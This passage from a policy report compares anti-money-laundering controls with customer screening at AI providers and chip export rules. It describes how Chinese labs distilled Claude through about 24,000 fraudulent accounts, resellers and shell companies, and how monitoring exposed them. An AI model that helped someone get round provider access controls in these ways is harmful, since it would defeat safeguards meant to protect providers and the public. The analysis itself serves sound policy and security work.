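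Law enforcement makes little use of currency reports relative to the number filed. Businesses filed about 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). That figure leaves out searches that some agencies run on copies in their own systems. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that the adjustment would have cut filings by at least 90 percent a year. This makes Egan and Heim's advice to review the computing threshold regularly look sensible.

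Investigators say the reports are useful. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91 percent of respondents who search the data called it valuable, and 90 percent said it helped them find new leads. But only about 1,400 people answered, and GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of between 2 and 10 percent in the surveys from 2018 to 2022. People who rely on a database are presumably more likely to answer a survey about it. FinCEN also cannot check the answers against results, because GAO found that no government-wide data exist on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) summarised an earlier GAO review, which found that law enforcement agencies gave FinCEN only limited data on how they used the reports.

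One part of the system works much like list-based screening. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and banks search their records for them. In 2025 investigators asked about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per suspect. List coverage isn't a problem here because investigators already have a suspect, but the search depends on banks having recorded their customers' real names. This is good evidence that identity records help investigators find the accounts of known suspects, but it does not show that checks when customers open accounts keep unknown criminals out.

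### False alarms in transaction monitoring

Software flags much of the suspicious activity that banks find by looking for patterns, such as a run of cash deposits just below $10,000 or money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives. An analyst reviews each alert and either closes it or files a suspicious activity report (SAR). Software vendors often say that more than 90 percent of alerts are false, but they have an interest in a high figure because they sell products meant to reduce false alerts. FinCEN's annual figures can't be used to check the claim because they count the reports banks file but not the alerts banks close.

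The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a true alert. If any alert that leads to a SAR counts, the bank's own analysts decide which alerts are true, and a SAR records a suspicion rather than a crime. Counting only alerts that lead to a conviction would make the rate far higher, but the false positives would then include many guilty customers who were never prosecuted. The regulators' tests of name-matching software avoided this problem because the testers knew which names were on the list, whereas nobody has a complete record of which of a bank's real transactions are criminal.

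The vendors' figure at least gives a sense of scale. If nine in ten alerts were false and every SAR began with an alert, 4.8 million SARs would mean 48 million alerts a year. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 4,700 people working full time, and a careful review of an account's history takes longer than that.

Banks also have good reason to file a report when in doubt, because they risk far more by missing a criminal than by filing needlessly. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

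### What the controls cost, and who pays

Estimates of worldwide spending on compliance vary by a factor of two. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* gives more than $200 billion for 2023. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, cite $200 billion to $400 billion a year. Pol's figure is $300 billion, from which he concludes that compliance costs a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Governments didn't introduce the controls to profit from seizures, though, and the controls could be worth the money even if they recovered nothing, provided they prevented enough trafficking and fraud.

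The compliance burden falls more heavily on small banks, as GAO found in a review covered by Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) studied counties that the White House has designated as centres of drug trafficking, where the national rules are the same as elsewhere but compliance costs small banks disproportionately more. When enforcement became stricter, small banks retreated from these counties and large banks expanded, while the total number of branches stayed stable. Lending shifted towards standardised, secured and government-supported loans. Total credit did not fall relative to other counties, and small businesses grew, so the study found no sign that the communities were worse off.

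Some customers lose their accounts. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a small charity that sends money to a war zone, and a proper check of the charity costs $500. The bank would lose money on the check but risk a fine if it skipped it, so it closes the account, even if the charity is honest. Closing the accounts of a whole group of customers or a whole country for this reason is called de-risking. The banks in the shell-company experiments showed the same tendency.

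The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) describes how financial institutions cut ties with poor countries that cannot meet the FATF's standards. Its example is South Sudan, which has trouble obtaining international finance and has lost some development aid. Coda Story, a news site, argues that the rules shut vulnerable and marginalised people out of banking while protecting big banks from competition. The mechanism is plausible and the examples are real, but reliable counts of honest customers who lose their accounts this way are hard to find.

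Delays are also poorly measured. Extra checks can slow down account openings and payments, and some of the effect may show up in trade figures. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's foreign trade fell by 3.7 percent in the four years after a FATF evaluation, although the drop was smaller where the country's rules became more like those of its trading partners. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent over the same period, perhaps because investors trusted the country more.

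### Whether stricter rules reduce crime

Defenders of the controls say that measuring them by seizures leaves out most of the benefit, because some criminals may give up, others have to pay more to launder their money, and bank records help convict people later. Critics reply that after more than thirty years these effects should be detectable. Nazzari and Reuter's review of the evidence, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no sign that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, but it did find that the system helps the authorities prosecute criminal enterprises.

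Rich countries tend to have stricter rules, less crime and better police, so comparing strict countries with lax ones doesn't settle the argument. Fracassi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the timing of the FATF's evaluations. The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, on a schedule it fixes at the start of each round. Countries make more than 85 percent of their improvement in the three years of the assessment. The researchers could therefore compare countries under assessment with countries that were still waiting or had already finished.

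Countries under assessment detected 31 percent more money-laundering cases than the others, or 37 percent more in another version of the study by Fracassi and colleagues. Drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud did not change measurably in the four years after the assessment. Part of the rise may come from prosecutors adding laundering charges because assessors are watching, but a rise of that size would be hard to explain without some improvement in detection.

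The lack of a measured effect on crime is weaker evidence. Fracassi and colleagues point out that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short. Stricter rules could also reduce crime while helping the police find more of it, which might leave recorded crime unchanged. The study's results make a large, rapid fall in crime unlikely but don't rule out a modest one.

*Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) found that bank deposits in Colombian areas with more drug trafficking grew more slowly after the government tightened its anti-money-laundering rules. The slowdown became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. As with the company-formation firms in tax havens, people seem to have reacted more to enforcement than to the written rule. Banks that had relied on deposits from those areas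 then lent less, including to businesses with no connection to drugs.

Criminals may respond to tighter banking controls by moving their money elsewhere. Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, found that after Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules, business activity grew in US counties with financial links to those centres. The growth was strongest among small firms, in sectors with a high risk of laundering and in areas with heavy drug trafficking. The researchers interpret it as the creation of front companies, which look like ordinary businesses but can be used to launder money. GI ACE's *Fighting illicit financial flows* (2026), a summary of research from an anti-corruption programme, also lists rapid adaptation to new laws among its main themes.

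These results partly support the defenders' claims. Launderers would hardly set up front companies in Ohio or Florida if the old Caribbean route were still as easy to use, so the rules must have made laundering harder. But many launderers could apparently manage the added difficulty, and neither study shows that the underlying crimes became rarer. When launderers move from a well-guarded bank to a poorly guarded one, the first bank's record improves but the total amount of laundering stays the same.

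It is also possible that nobody has properly tried the controls. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that virtually every large American and West European bank has paid fines for money-laundering violations, some involving board members. The United States pressed other countries to adopt the rules but exempted its own lawyers and estate agents from important parts of them. On this view, the system could work if banks and governments did what they promised. Pol calls blaming banks a "convenient fiction" and thinks the design is at fault. The fines support the first view, but the same violations have recurred for so long that a realistic forecast for any similar scheme should assume patchy compliance.

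The defenders' best-supported claim is the one about records. Investigators find reports on most of their tax-crime suspects, and banks locate thousands of accounts for investigators each year. Nazzari and Reuter, otherwise severe critics, accept that this helps. The controls may also deter crime, but this is unproven.

### What carries over to AI

Banks get several chances to correct a mistake. A launderer they accept by mistake has to keep moving money through his account, and each payment leaves a record at both ends. Sometimes the money can also be recovered. Victims of online fraud reported $362.6 million in losses to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program in fiscal 2025. Foreign and American partners froze $182.2 million of it, and $95.5 million, about a quarter of the reported losses, went back to the victims. Recovery is much better under this program than in the worldwide estimates because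 the victim knows about the crime, reports it quickly and can say where the money went.

Once an AI model has explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the provider can't take the explanation back by closing the customer's account, and the customer may have needed only one conversation to get it. Nor can a provider recall a distilled copy of its model from a rival's computers. In the worst cases, screening customers before they get access therefore matters more for AI than for banking, but the banks' record gives little reason to expect screening to stop people whom nobody suspects.

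Slower kinds of misuse resemble banking more closely. A distillation campaign needs many requests, so a provider that detects and stops it halfway leaves the rival with a poorer copy of the model. A compute provider can likewise cut off a training run before it finishes. In these cases, failing to flag a customer at sign-up does limited damage if someone is still monitoring the account.

The incentives to catch bad customers also differ. Launderers are often profitable for banks, and Global Anticorruption Blog cites research suggesting that large fines do not hurt banks' share prices. Distillation harms the AI company itself, so the company has its own reason to look for it. A customer who wants help with a weapon pays the same subscription as everyone else, and most of the harm would fall on other people. An AI company is therefore likely to work hardest against customers who threaten its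 business, unless the law or its own ethical standards require it to do more about the others.

De-risking could carry over to AI almost unchanged. An AI provider earns little from a typical individual customer, so refusing a whole country may be cheaper than examining the people in it. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer was an extreme example.

The law treats the two industries very differently. An American bank must report suspicious activity and may not tell the customer that it has done so. The law protects the bank and its staff from civil suits over the report. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act separately protects financial institutions that share their suspicions with one another. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share by 2025, though only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total, mentioned such an exchange.

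AI providers appear to have no general duty to report suspicious customers and no general legal protection for doing so. The Bank Secrecy Act covers casinos and dealers in precious metals as well as banks, but not companies that sell access to models. American online services must, however, report child sexual abuse material they discover, and the law limits their liability for doing so. Privacy law also lets communications providers disclose customers' messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. California and the EU require developers of the most capable models to report serious safety incidents, which is different from reporting a suspicious customer. Outside these cases, an AI company that suspects a customer of planning an attack largely has to decide for itself whether to call the police, and no bureau like FinCEN exists to receive its report and compare it with reports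 from its competitors.

A law that applied the banks' reporting rules to AI companies would fill that gap, but it would probably also produce the same flood of reports. An AI company that could be fined for not reporting and was protected when it did would, like a bank, have reason to file when in doubt. If a company with a billion users reported one in 10,000 of them each year, the authorities would receive 100,000 reports a year, many of them about private conversations.

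## Restricted and malicious users at AI model providers

No bureau collects reports on suspicious AI customers, so most public knowledge about them comes from AI companies' announcements and from journalists. The best-documented cases concern Chinese companies that wanted to copy an American model or just use one. Published accounts of fraudsters, hackers and propagandists are less detailed and often don't explain how they were detected.

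### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Signals that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship | Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts; request metadata that led to individual researchers |
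| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that fitted its published product plans |

Request metadata is the technical information that accompanies a request, as opposed to its text.

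MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek for about 1 percent, but the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to what each laboratory gained. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and a developer can use such grades to train another model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which made each reply a worked example for training.

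The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but a busy programmer could send that many requests in a month or two. A cap on each account's use would therefore have either missed most of these accounts or blocked many honest customers. The accounts stood out because they acted together. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, a user asks Claude to be an expert data analyst who gives insights based on real data. One such request is ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

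No list could have stopped these campaigns at sign-up. Anthropic's ban on customers in China already covered all three laboratories, but the accounts were not in their names, so almost nothing could be traced back to them.

Anthropic eventually found names, including those of particular DeepSeek researchers, in the traffic rather than on the application forms. Providers can use this kind of information to build a different sort of list. Once investigators know that a payment card belongs to a fraudulent account, the provider can search for every other account that uses the card. Such a list contains only what monitoring has already found, and it goes out of date as soon as the customer changes the card.

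Monitoring had a mixed record too. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But MiniMax also got more than 13 million replies, and Anthropic does not estimate how much they improved MiniMax's model.

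Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each attribution and that industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of them, but it has not published the logs. Its count of coordinated accounts is probably more reliable than its identification of who was behind them.

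### The resellers in between

According to Anthropic, the laboratories used most of these accounts through commercial proxy services, which hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to Claude and other American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts were among the 24,000. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and they replace each account that Anthropic closes.

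The trade appears to be large. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where as many as six of 30 companies resell access to AI, and puts the number of such businesses in China in the tens of thousands. IANS, an Indian news agency, took these figures from a South Korean newspaper, which drew partly on the American outlet The Information. Haidian is the centre of Beijing's technology industry, so its office buildings are hardly typical. The figures are too unreliable to use in calculations, but they are consistent with Anthropic's description of networks with thousands of accounts.

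Many of the resellers' customers are scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Anthropic's rules exclude them, but few of them can be dangerous. Their subscriptions help pay for the networks that the laboratories also use, and their requests make the laboratories' traffic harder to detect. Banning a whole country therefore has a drawback that banning a short list of named laboratories would not. If ordinary Chinese programmers could buy from Anthropic directly, the resellers would lose much of their business and the remaining traffic would look more suspicious.

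Given its view of Chinese law, Anthropic would not accept that the excluded businesses are harmless. A laboratory could also pay individuals to open accounts directly, which would recreate the networks on a smaller scale. The strength of the argument against the ban depends on how much of the resellers' income comes from harmless users, which nobody seems to have measured.

Resale also weakens identity verification, because the provider checks the account holder while somebody else writes the requests. An invented account holder may fail the check, but a real person who has rented out their account will pass it.

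IANS reports that as American companies tightened their controls, resellers began to set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States and to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's fictitious consultants tried to buy the same kind of company by email. The resellers use theirs to get access to AI, and list-based screening is no more useful against shell companies here than it was there.

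Large companies have reportedly used similar routes to get access for themselves. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, names Ant Group and ByteDance among the Chinese companies that reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* mentions Microsoft's Azure as one of the services. When a cloud company resells a model, it does part of the screening through its sales staff and sign-up forms. A buyer can then try several sellers of the same model and get around the ban through whichever one screens least carefully.

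Anthropic announced several countermeasures in February, none of which involved comparing names with a list. The only one that applied at sign-up strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts most often used. The others were software that looks for distillation and coordinated accounts, the exchange of technical indicators with other companies and the authorities, and changes to make Claude's replies less useful for training a rival model.

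Anthropic has since used behaviour to decide whose identity to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes a policy, in effect from 12 November 2026, under which Anthropic can request documents after access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale. One customer posted that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but Anthropic later withdrew access anyway, while others said they had passed with Chinese passports and kept their accounts. Some of these differing decisions may be correct, because the policy concerns where people live and who owns their company, and a Chinese citizen may live in Canada. But another customer reported having an account approved on 31 October and closed after a second review on 12 November, which suggests that the criteria or the reviewers' judgement had changed.

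### Listed companies that bought openly

The Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent did not have to hide. Their parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* in July 2026 that they had supplied all three subsidiaries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, called the arrangement a "side door".

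The sales were legal, so the problem was a gap in the rule rather than a failure of matching. The sellers could tell whose subsidiaries they were serving, but no law or company policy required them to act on it, so the action factor was zero. By contrast, a rule would have excluded DeepSeek's accounts at Anthropic, but there was no name to apply it to.

A stronger listing might not have prevented the sales. Export controls target particular companies and places, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* explains, and a company incorporated in Singapore can sign contracts that its parent on the mainland cannot. Access to a model also may not count as an export. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". On that reading, moving all three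 groups from the Pentagon's list to the Commerce Department's Entity List would not by itself have made the sales illegal. Wolf thought Congress might now update the controls, and gave the example of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that was in committee in June.

OpenAI defended the sales by saying that it can supervise these customers and detect distillation. It added that a company's origin is not the only factor in its decisions, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google pointed to its ban on distillation but conceded that sophisticated actors can get around geographical restrictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

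OpenAI had already suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it reported the matter to the US government. This is some evidence that a provider can monitor a risky customer and cut it off, but OpenAI has not published how much the users had extracted by then or how long it took to notice. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the *Financial Times* had contacted it. The Pentagon's listing does not seem to have influenced the suspension.

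Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, told the newspaper that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, wherever they connect from. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies is close to that position, but it did not stop Alibaba from using Claude, if Anthropic's account is right. In June, Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Alibaba has not commented on the allegation and is asking a US court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

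The two Alibaba cases are close to a natural comparison because the same listed group appears at a provider that accepts some Chinese-owned customers and at one that bans them all. OpenAI identified the users as Alibaba's and suspended them, while Anthropic first had to find about 25,000 accounts under other names. A company that knows who its risky customers are can also watch their accounts together, which is the easiest way to spot distillation.

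The comparison doesn't settle which policy is better. A customer that OpenAI accepts gets reliable service without paying a reseller, and may extract a great deal before anyone objects. A company could also use an honest account and thousands of false ones at the same provider, and OpenAI may have found only the honest ones. The comparison supports only a narrower claim, that a ban makes some of the customers it covers untraceable, because an excluded company that still wants access stops applying in its own name.

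### Cases in the companies' threat reports

Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists appear mainly in the "threat reports" that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, describes ten cases. Anthropic (2025), an August report on the misuse of Claude, also has ten case studies, according to Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale*. In October, OpenAI published a second report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) summarises its coverage of hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) followed in February.

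The table has 20 cases. Fifteen come from overviews of these four reports and of an earlier one that Anthropic published in March 2025. Three are the distillation campaigns, and two are the Alibaba cases. The sample does not include Google's threat reports. "Not stated" means that the overview does not give the answer, though the investigators may well have known it.

| Source | Cases | Type of actor | On a public list? | Found through |
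|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 1: influence campaigns for several clients | Commercial operator | Not stated | Behaviour |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 2: a job scam, probably from Cambodia, and spam comments, apparently from the Philippines | Fraudsters; not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 3: a shop for stolen card details, a romance-scam bot and a service selling synthetic identities | Criminal businesses | Not stated | Not stated |
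| OpenAI, October 2025 | 1: proposals for systems to monitor social media | Apparently individuals | Not stated | Not stated |
| SiliconANGLE, October 2025 | 1: work on malware | Russian-language groups | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3: distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | AI companies | Not stated | Behaviour |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 2: scams | Fraudsters | Not stated | Not stated |
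| OpenAI, February 2026 | 5: four covert influence operations and one of "virtual targeting" | At least one Chinese operator; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Il Sole 24 Ore, July 2026 | 1: alleged distillation of Claude | Alibaba | Yes, the Pentagon's | Not stated |
| Il Sole 24 Ore, July 2026 | 1: suspected distillation at OpenAI | Users affiliated with Alibaba | Parent is, on the Pentagon's | Behaviour |

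In all five cases with a stated method, the provider noticed what the customer was doing. In the March 2025 case, it used classifiers, which are programs that look for harmful requests and replies, and software that searches large numbers of conversations for patterns. No overview attributes the initial discovery to an identity check, a match with a list or a tip, although partners corroborated some of the distillation findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted against Alibaba in June 2026, but the published accounts don't show whether one company's discovery helped the other.

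Only Alibaba is known to have been on a list. Some of the other 18 actors may be on one too, particularly the influence operators if they work for a government agency or a sanctioned company. But a list would probably have missed most of them, for reasons the table suggests.

The scammers and the sellers of stolen cards are the kind of criminal group that is hardest to trace. One of the businesses in Anthropic's August report supplied synthetic identities, which other criminals could use to pass a provider's checks. A provider that verified the influence operator with several clients would still not know who was paying the operator.

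A list that names a ministry also won't match a police official's personal account. OpenAI thinks the accounts that asked ChatGPT for plans to monitor social media reflected "individual rather than institutional" use, though it presents them as a glimpse of how authoritarian governments abuse AI.

Location rules should in principle have excluded some of these users. The June 2025 report describes influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran, where OpenAI does not support its services. Those users must have connected, or appeared to connect, from other countries.

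Even without a list to check against, knowing who customers were could have helped reviewers judge ambiguous requests. A meaningful share of the activity in these investigations falls into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A reviewer would judge a request to translate flirtatious messages differently if it came from a dating-advice columnist than if it came from a company with 200 new accounts and no website. But the provider would have to know its customers' true identities, and the customers it most wants to understand have the most reason to lie about who they are.

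OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that malicious actors seldom limit themselves to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Each company can close only its own accounts, so an actor banned by one provider can try again at another.

### Users who never appear in a threat report

The threat reports describe people who got in and were later caught. They leave out everyone whom screening turned away or discouraged, and everyone whom the provider has never found. The table would therefore look much the same even if lists worked well, so it doesn't show that lists are useless or that only monitoring is effective.

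Suppose that 1,000 dangerous people apply to each of two companies, and that 200 of them are on a list. Company A screens perfectly and refuses all 200. Company B does not screen at all. Both then find one in ten of the dangerous customers who got in:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at sign-up | 200 | 0 |
| Admitted | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found later by monitoring | 80 | 100 |
| Listed people among those found | 0 | About 20 |

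Company A's threat report would contain no listed people, but that wouldn't prove that its list had achieved nothing. If Company B chose ten of its 100 cases at random for publication, the report would include about two listed people on average, with roughly a one in ten chance of including none. A single ten-case report with no listed people therefore cannot distinguish perfect screening from no screening. Finding a listed customer among a company's users is at least evidence that screening missed the customer, or that a rule allowed the customer in, as with Alibaba.

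The finding that behaviour exposed every case with a stated detection method has the same weakness, because anyone who has passed the sign-up checks can be discovered only by something that happens afterwards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, lists four ways they identify suspicious activity: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Sign-up screening isn't on the list, but the omission means little because this team investigates existing users.

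Providers publish only some of the cases they detect, which narrows the sample again. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About 560 of them, or 67.3 percent, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. That is many times the number of hacking cases in Anthropic's published reports, and the company says the team behind those reports looks for sophisticated misuse. The reports underrepresent clumsy offenders, who may be the most numerous.

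Users who were never found probably differ from those who were. Distillation is easy to notice because it takes millions of requests with a common pattern. A lone offender who asks a dozen careful questions about a pathogen leaves far less to detect, so the reports are least informative about the customers who could do the most harm with the fewest requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes biological misuse among its seven areas of harm. This shows that such users exist and that Anthropic can find some of them, but not how many it misses.

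The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Tighter access and stronger safeguards may have kept offenders out, but offenders also had much less time to misuse these models than the older ones, and investigators had less time to notice. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still new in June, when the nationality order took them offline for over two weeks.

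The record would be far more useful if each provider published two more numbers. The first is how many applicants it refuses for each reason, with some follow-up on how many were truly dangerous. The second is the share of never-flagged users who are dangerous, which it could estimate by examining a random sample of accounts. The first would be easy to publish, yet EconoTimes found that Anthropic had released no totals for identity checks or account closures by 12 November.

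The second takes a lot of work because dangerous users are so rare. If they are one in 100,000, as in the earlier example of a provider with 10 million customers, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would most likely contain none. The provider would have to examine about 300,000 accounts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At ten minutes per account, that would take about 30 employees a year, and they would still have to recognise the dangerous user when they reached that account. Software could read the accounts faster, but it would tend to overlook the same users that the provider's monitoring had already missed.

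## Chips and rented computing power

A model provider has to find a few dangerous accounts among millions. A company that rents out large clusters of AI chips has far fewer customers to check, and their contracts are large enough to justify asking questions before signing. Egan and Heim built their scheme on this difference. Inspectors can also visit the buildings that house the chips.

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives an idea of the contracts involved. It sets a threshold of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure American export rules use for chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold, as do about 200 of the newer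 B300s. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting 200 of them for a year costs about $12.6 million. A provider can afford to investigate a customer who spends that much, but not one who pays $20 a month.

The threshold of 760 chips is lower than the one Egan and Heim had in mind. The largest customers in their scheme would have had something like 20,000 chips, about 26 times as many. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips running all year would do about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that example's threshold. The US government has therefore chosen to cover more customers, though still very few compared with the number a chatbot company has.

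Having few customers should help most with traceability. Suppose a rule covers every large Chinese renter and a provider's investigators trace 80 percent of them to their real owners, though the record so far gives some reason to doubt that figure. If matching and action each succeed 90 percent of the time, the provider would stop about 65 percent of these renters, compared with 12 percent in the first illustration.

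### What each rule requires a provider to know

Three US measures from 2026 and one bill bear on the question. None of them relies mainly on a list of names.

| Measure | What the seller or provider must find out | Would a list check answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| January licence rule | Who will use the chips remotely, where their parent companies are based, and whether any are military or restricted | Only for users who are on a list |
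| May guidance | Where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | No |
| November rule | Whether a data centre will supply more than the threshold to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries | No |
| Remote Access Security Act (not yet law) | Depends on rules the Commerce Department would write | Unknown |

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), concerns chips sold to China itself. Under it, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips of the H200's class and began deciding case by case. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers,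 and an independent American laboratory must test every shipment.

The applicant must also describe the KYC procedures of the company that will receive the chips. These have to keep out military users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List, including any who would connect remotely. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the applicant must list for Commerce the intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The recipient may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless Commerce agrees.

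This is closer to vetted access than to a blacklist, because officials see the names before the chips leave the United States. They can check the names against their lists, but the ban on military users applies to any company that meets the legal definition, listed or not. In CSET's sample, only 8 percent of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were on a US list, so officials would have to investigate the others one by one.

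The January rule is weak because it leaves the daily screening to the recipient. A Chinese cloud company would have to turn away customers its own government may favour to satisfy a foreign government. It has some reason to do so, since it will want more chips later. The Bureau promises to confirm applicants' statements routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could mean anything from a phone call to an inspection. The laboratory test doesn't help, because it measures the chips and not their users. The Bureau expects about 100 more applications a year and estimates the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes each, which can't include much tracing of a cloud company's customers.

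A Chinese company can avoid the January conditions if a subsidiary abroad can buy the chips without a licence. Commerce began requiring licences for sales to such subsidiaries in November 2023. Sellers became unsure whether this requirement still applied after Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On 31 May 2026, Commerce stated that the 2023 requirement still applied, wherever the subsidiary operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

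A seller can often tell from a company's website where its parent is headquartered. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for example, is open about its parent. This is much harder to establish for a new company with a local director and private investors, and if the investors are individuals, there may be no Chinese parent company to find. The headquarters test still covers far more companies than the suspended Affiliates Rule would have, because the parent does not have to be on any list.

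### From selling chips to renting them

Even after the May guidance, a Malaysian company could buy chips and rent them to a Chinese laboratory that could not lawfully import them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. The Bureau repeated this view in 2014. The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round shipment limits, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

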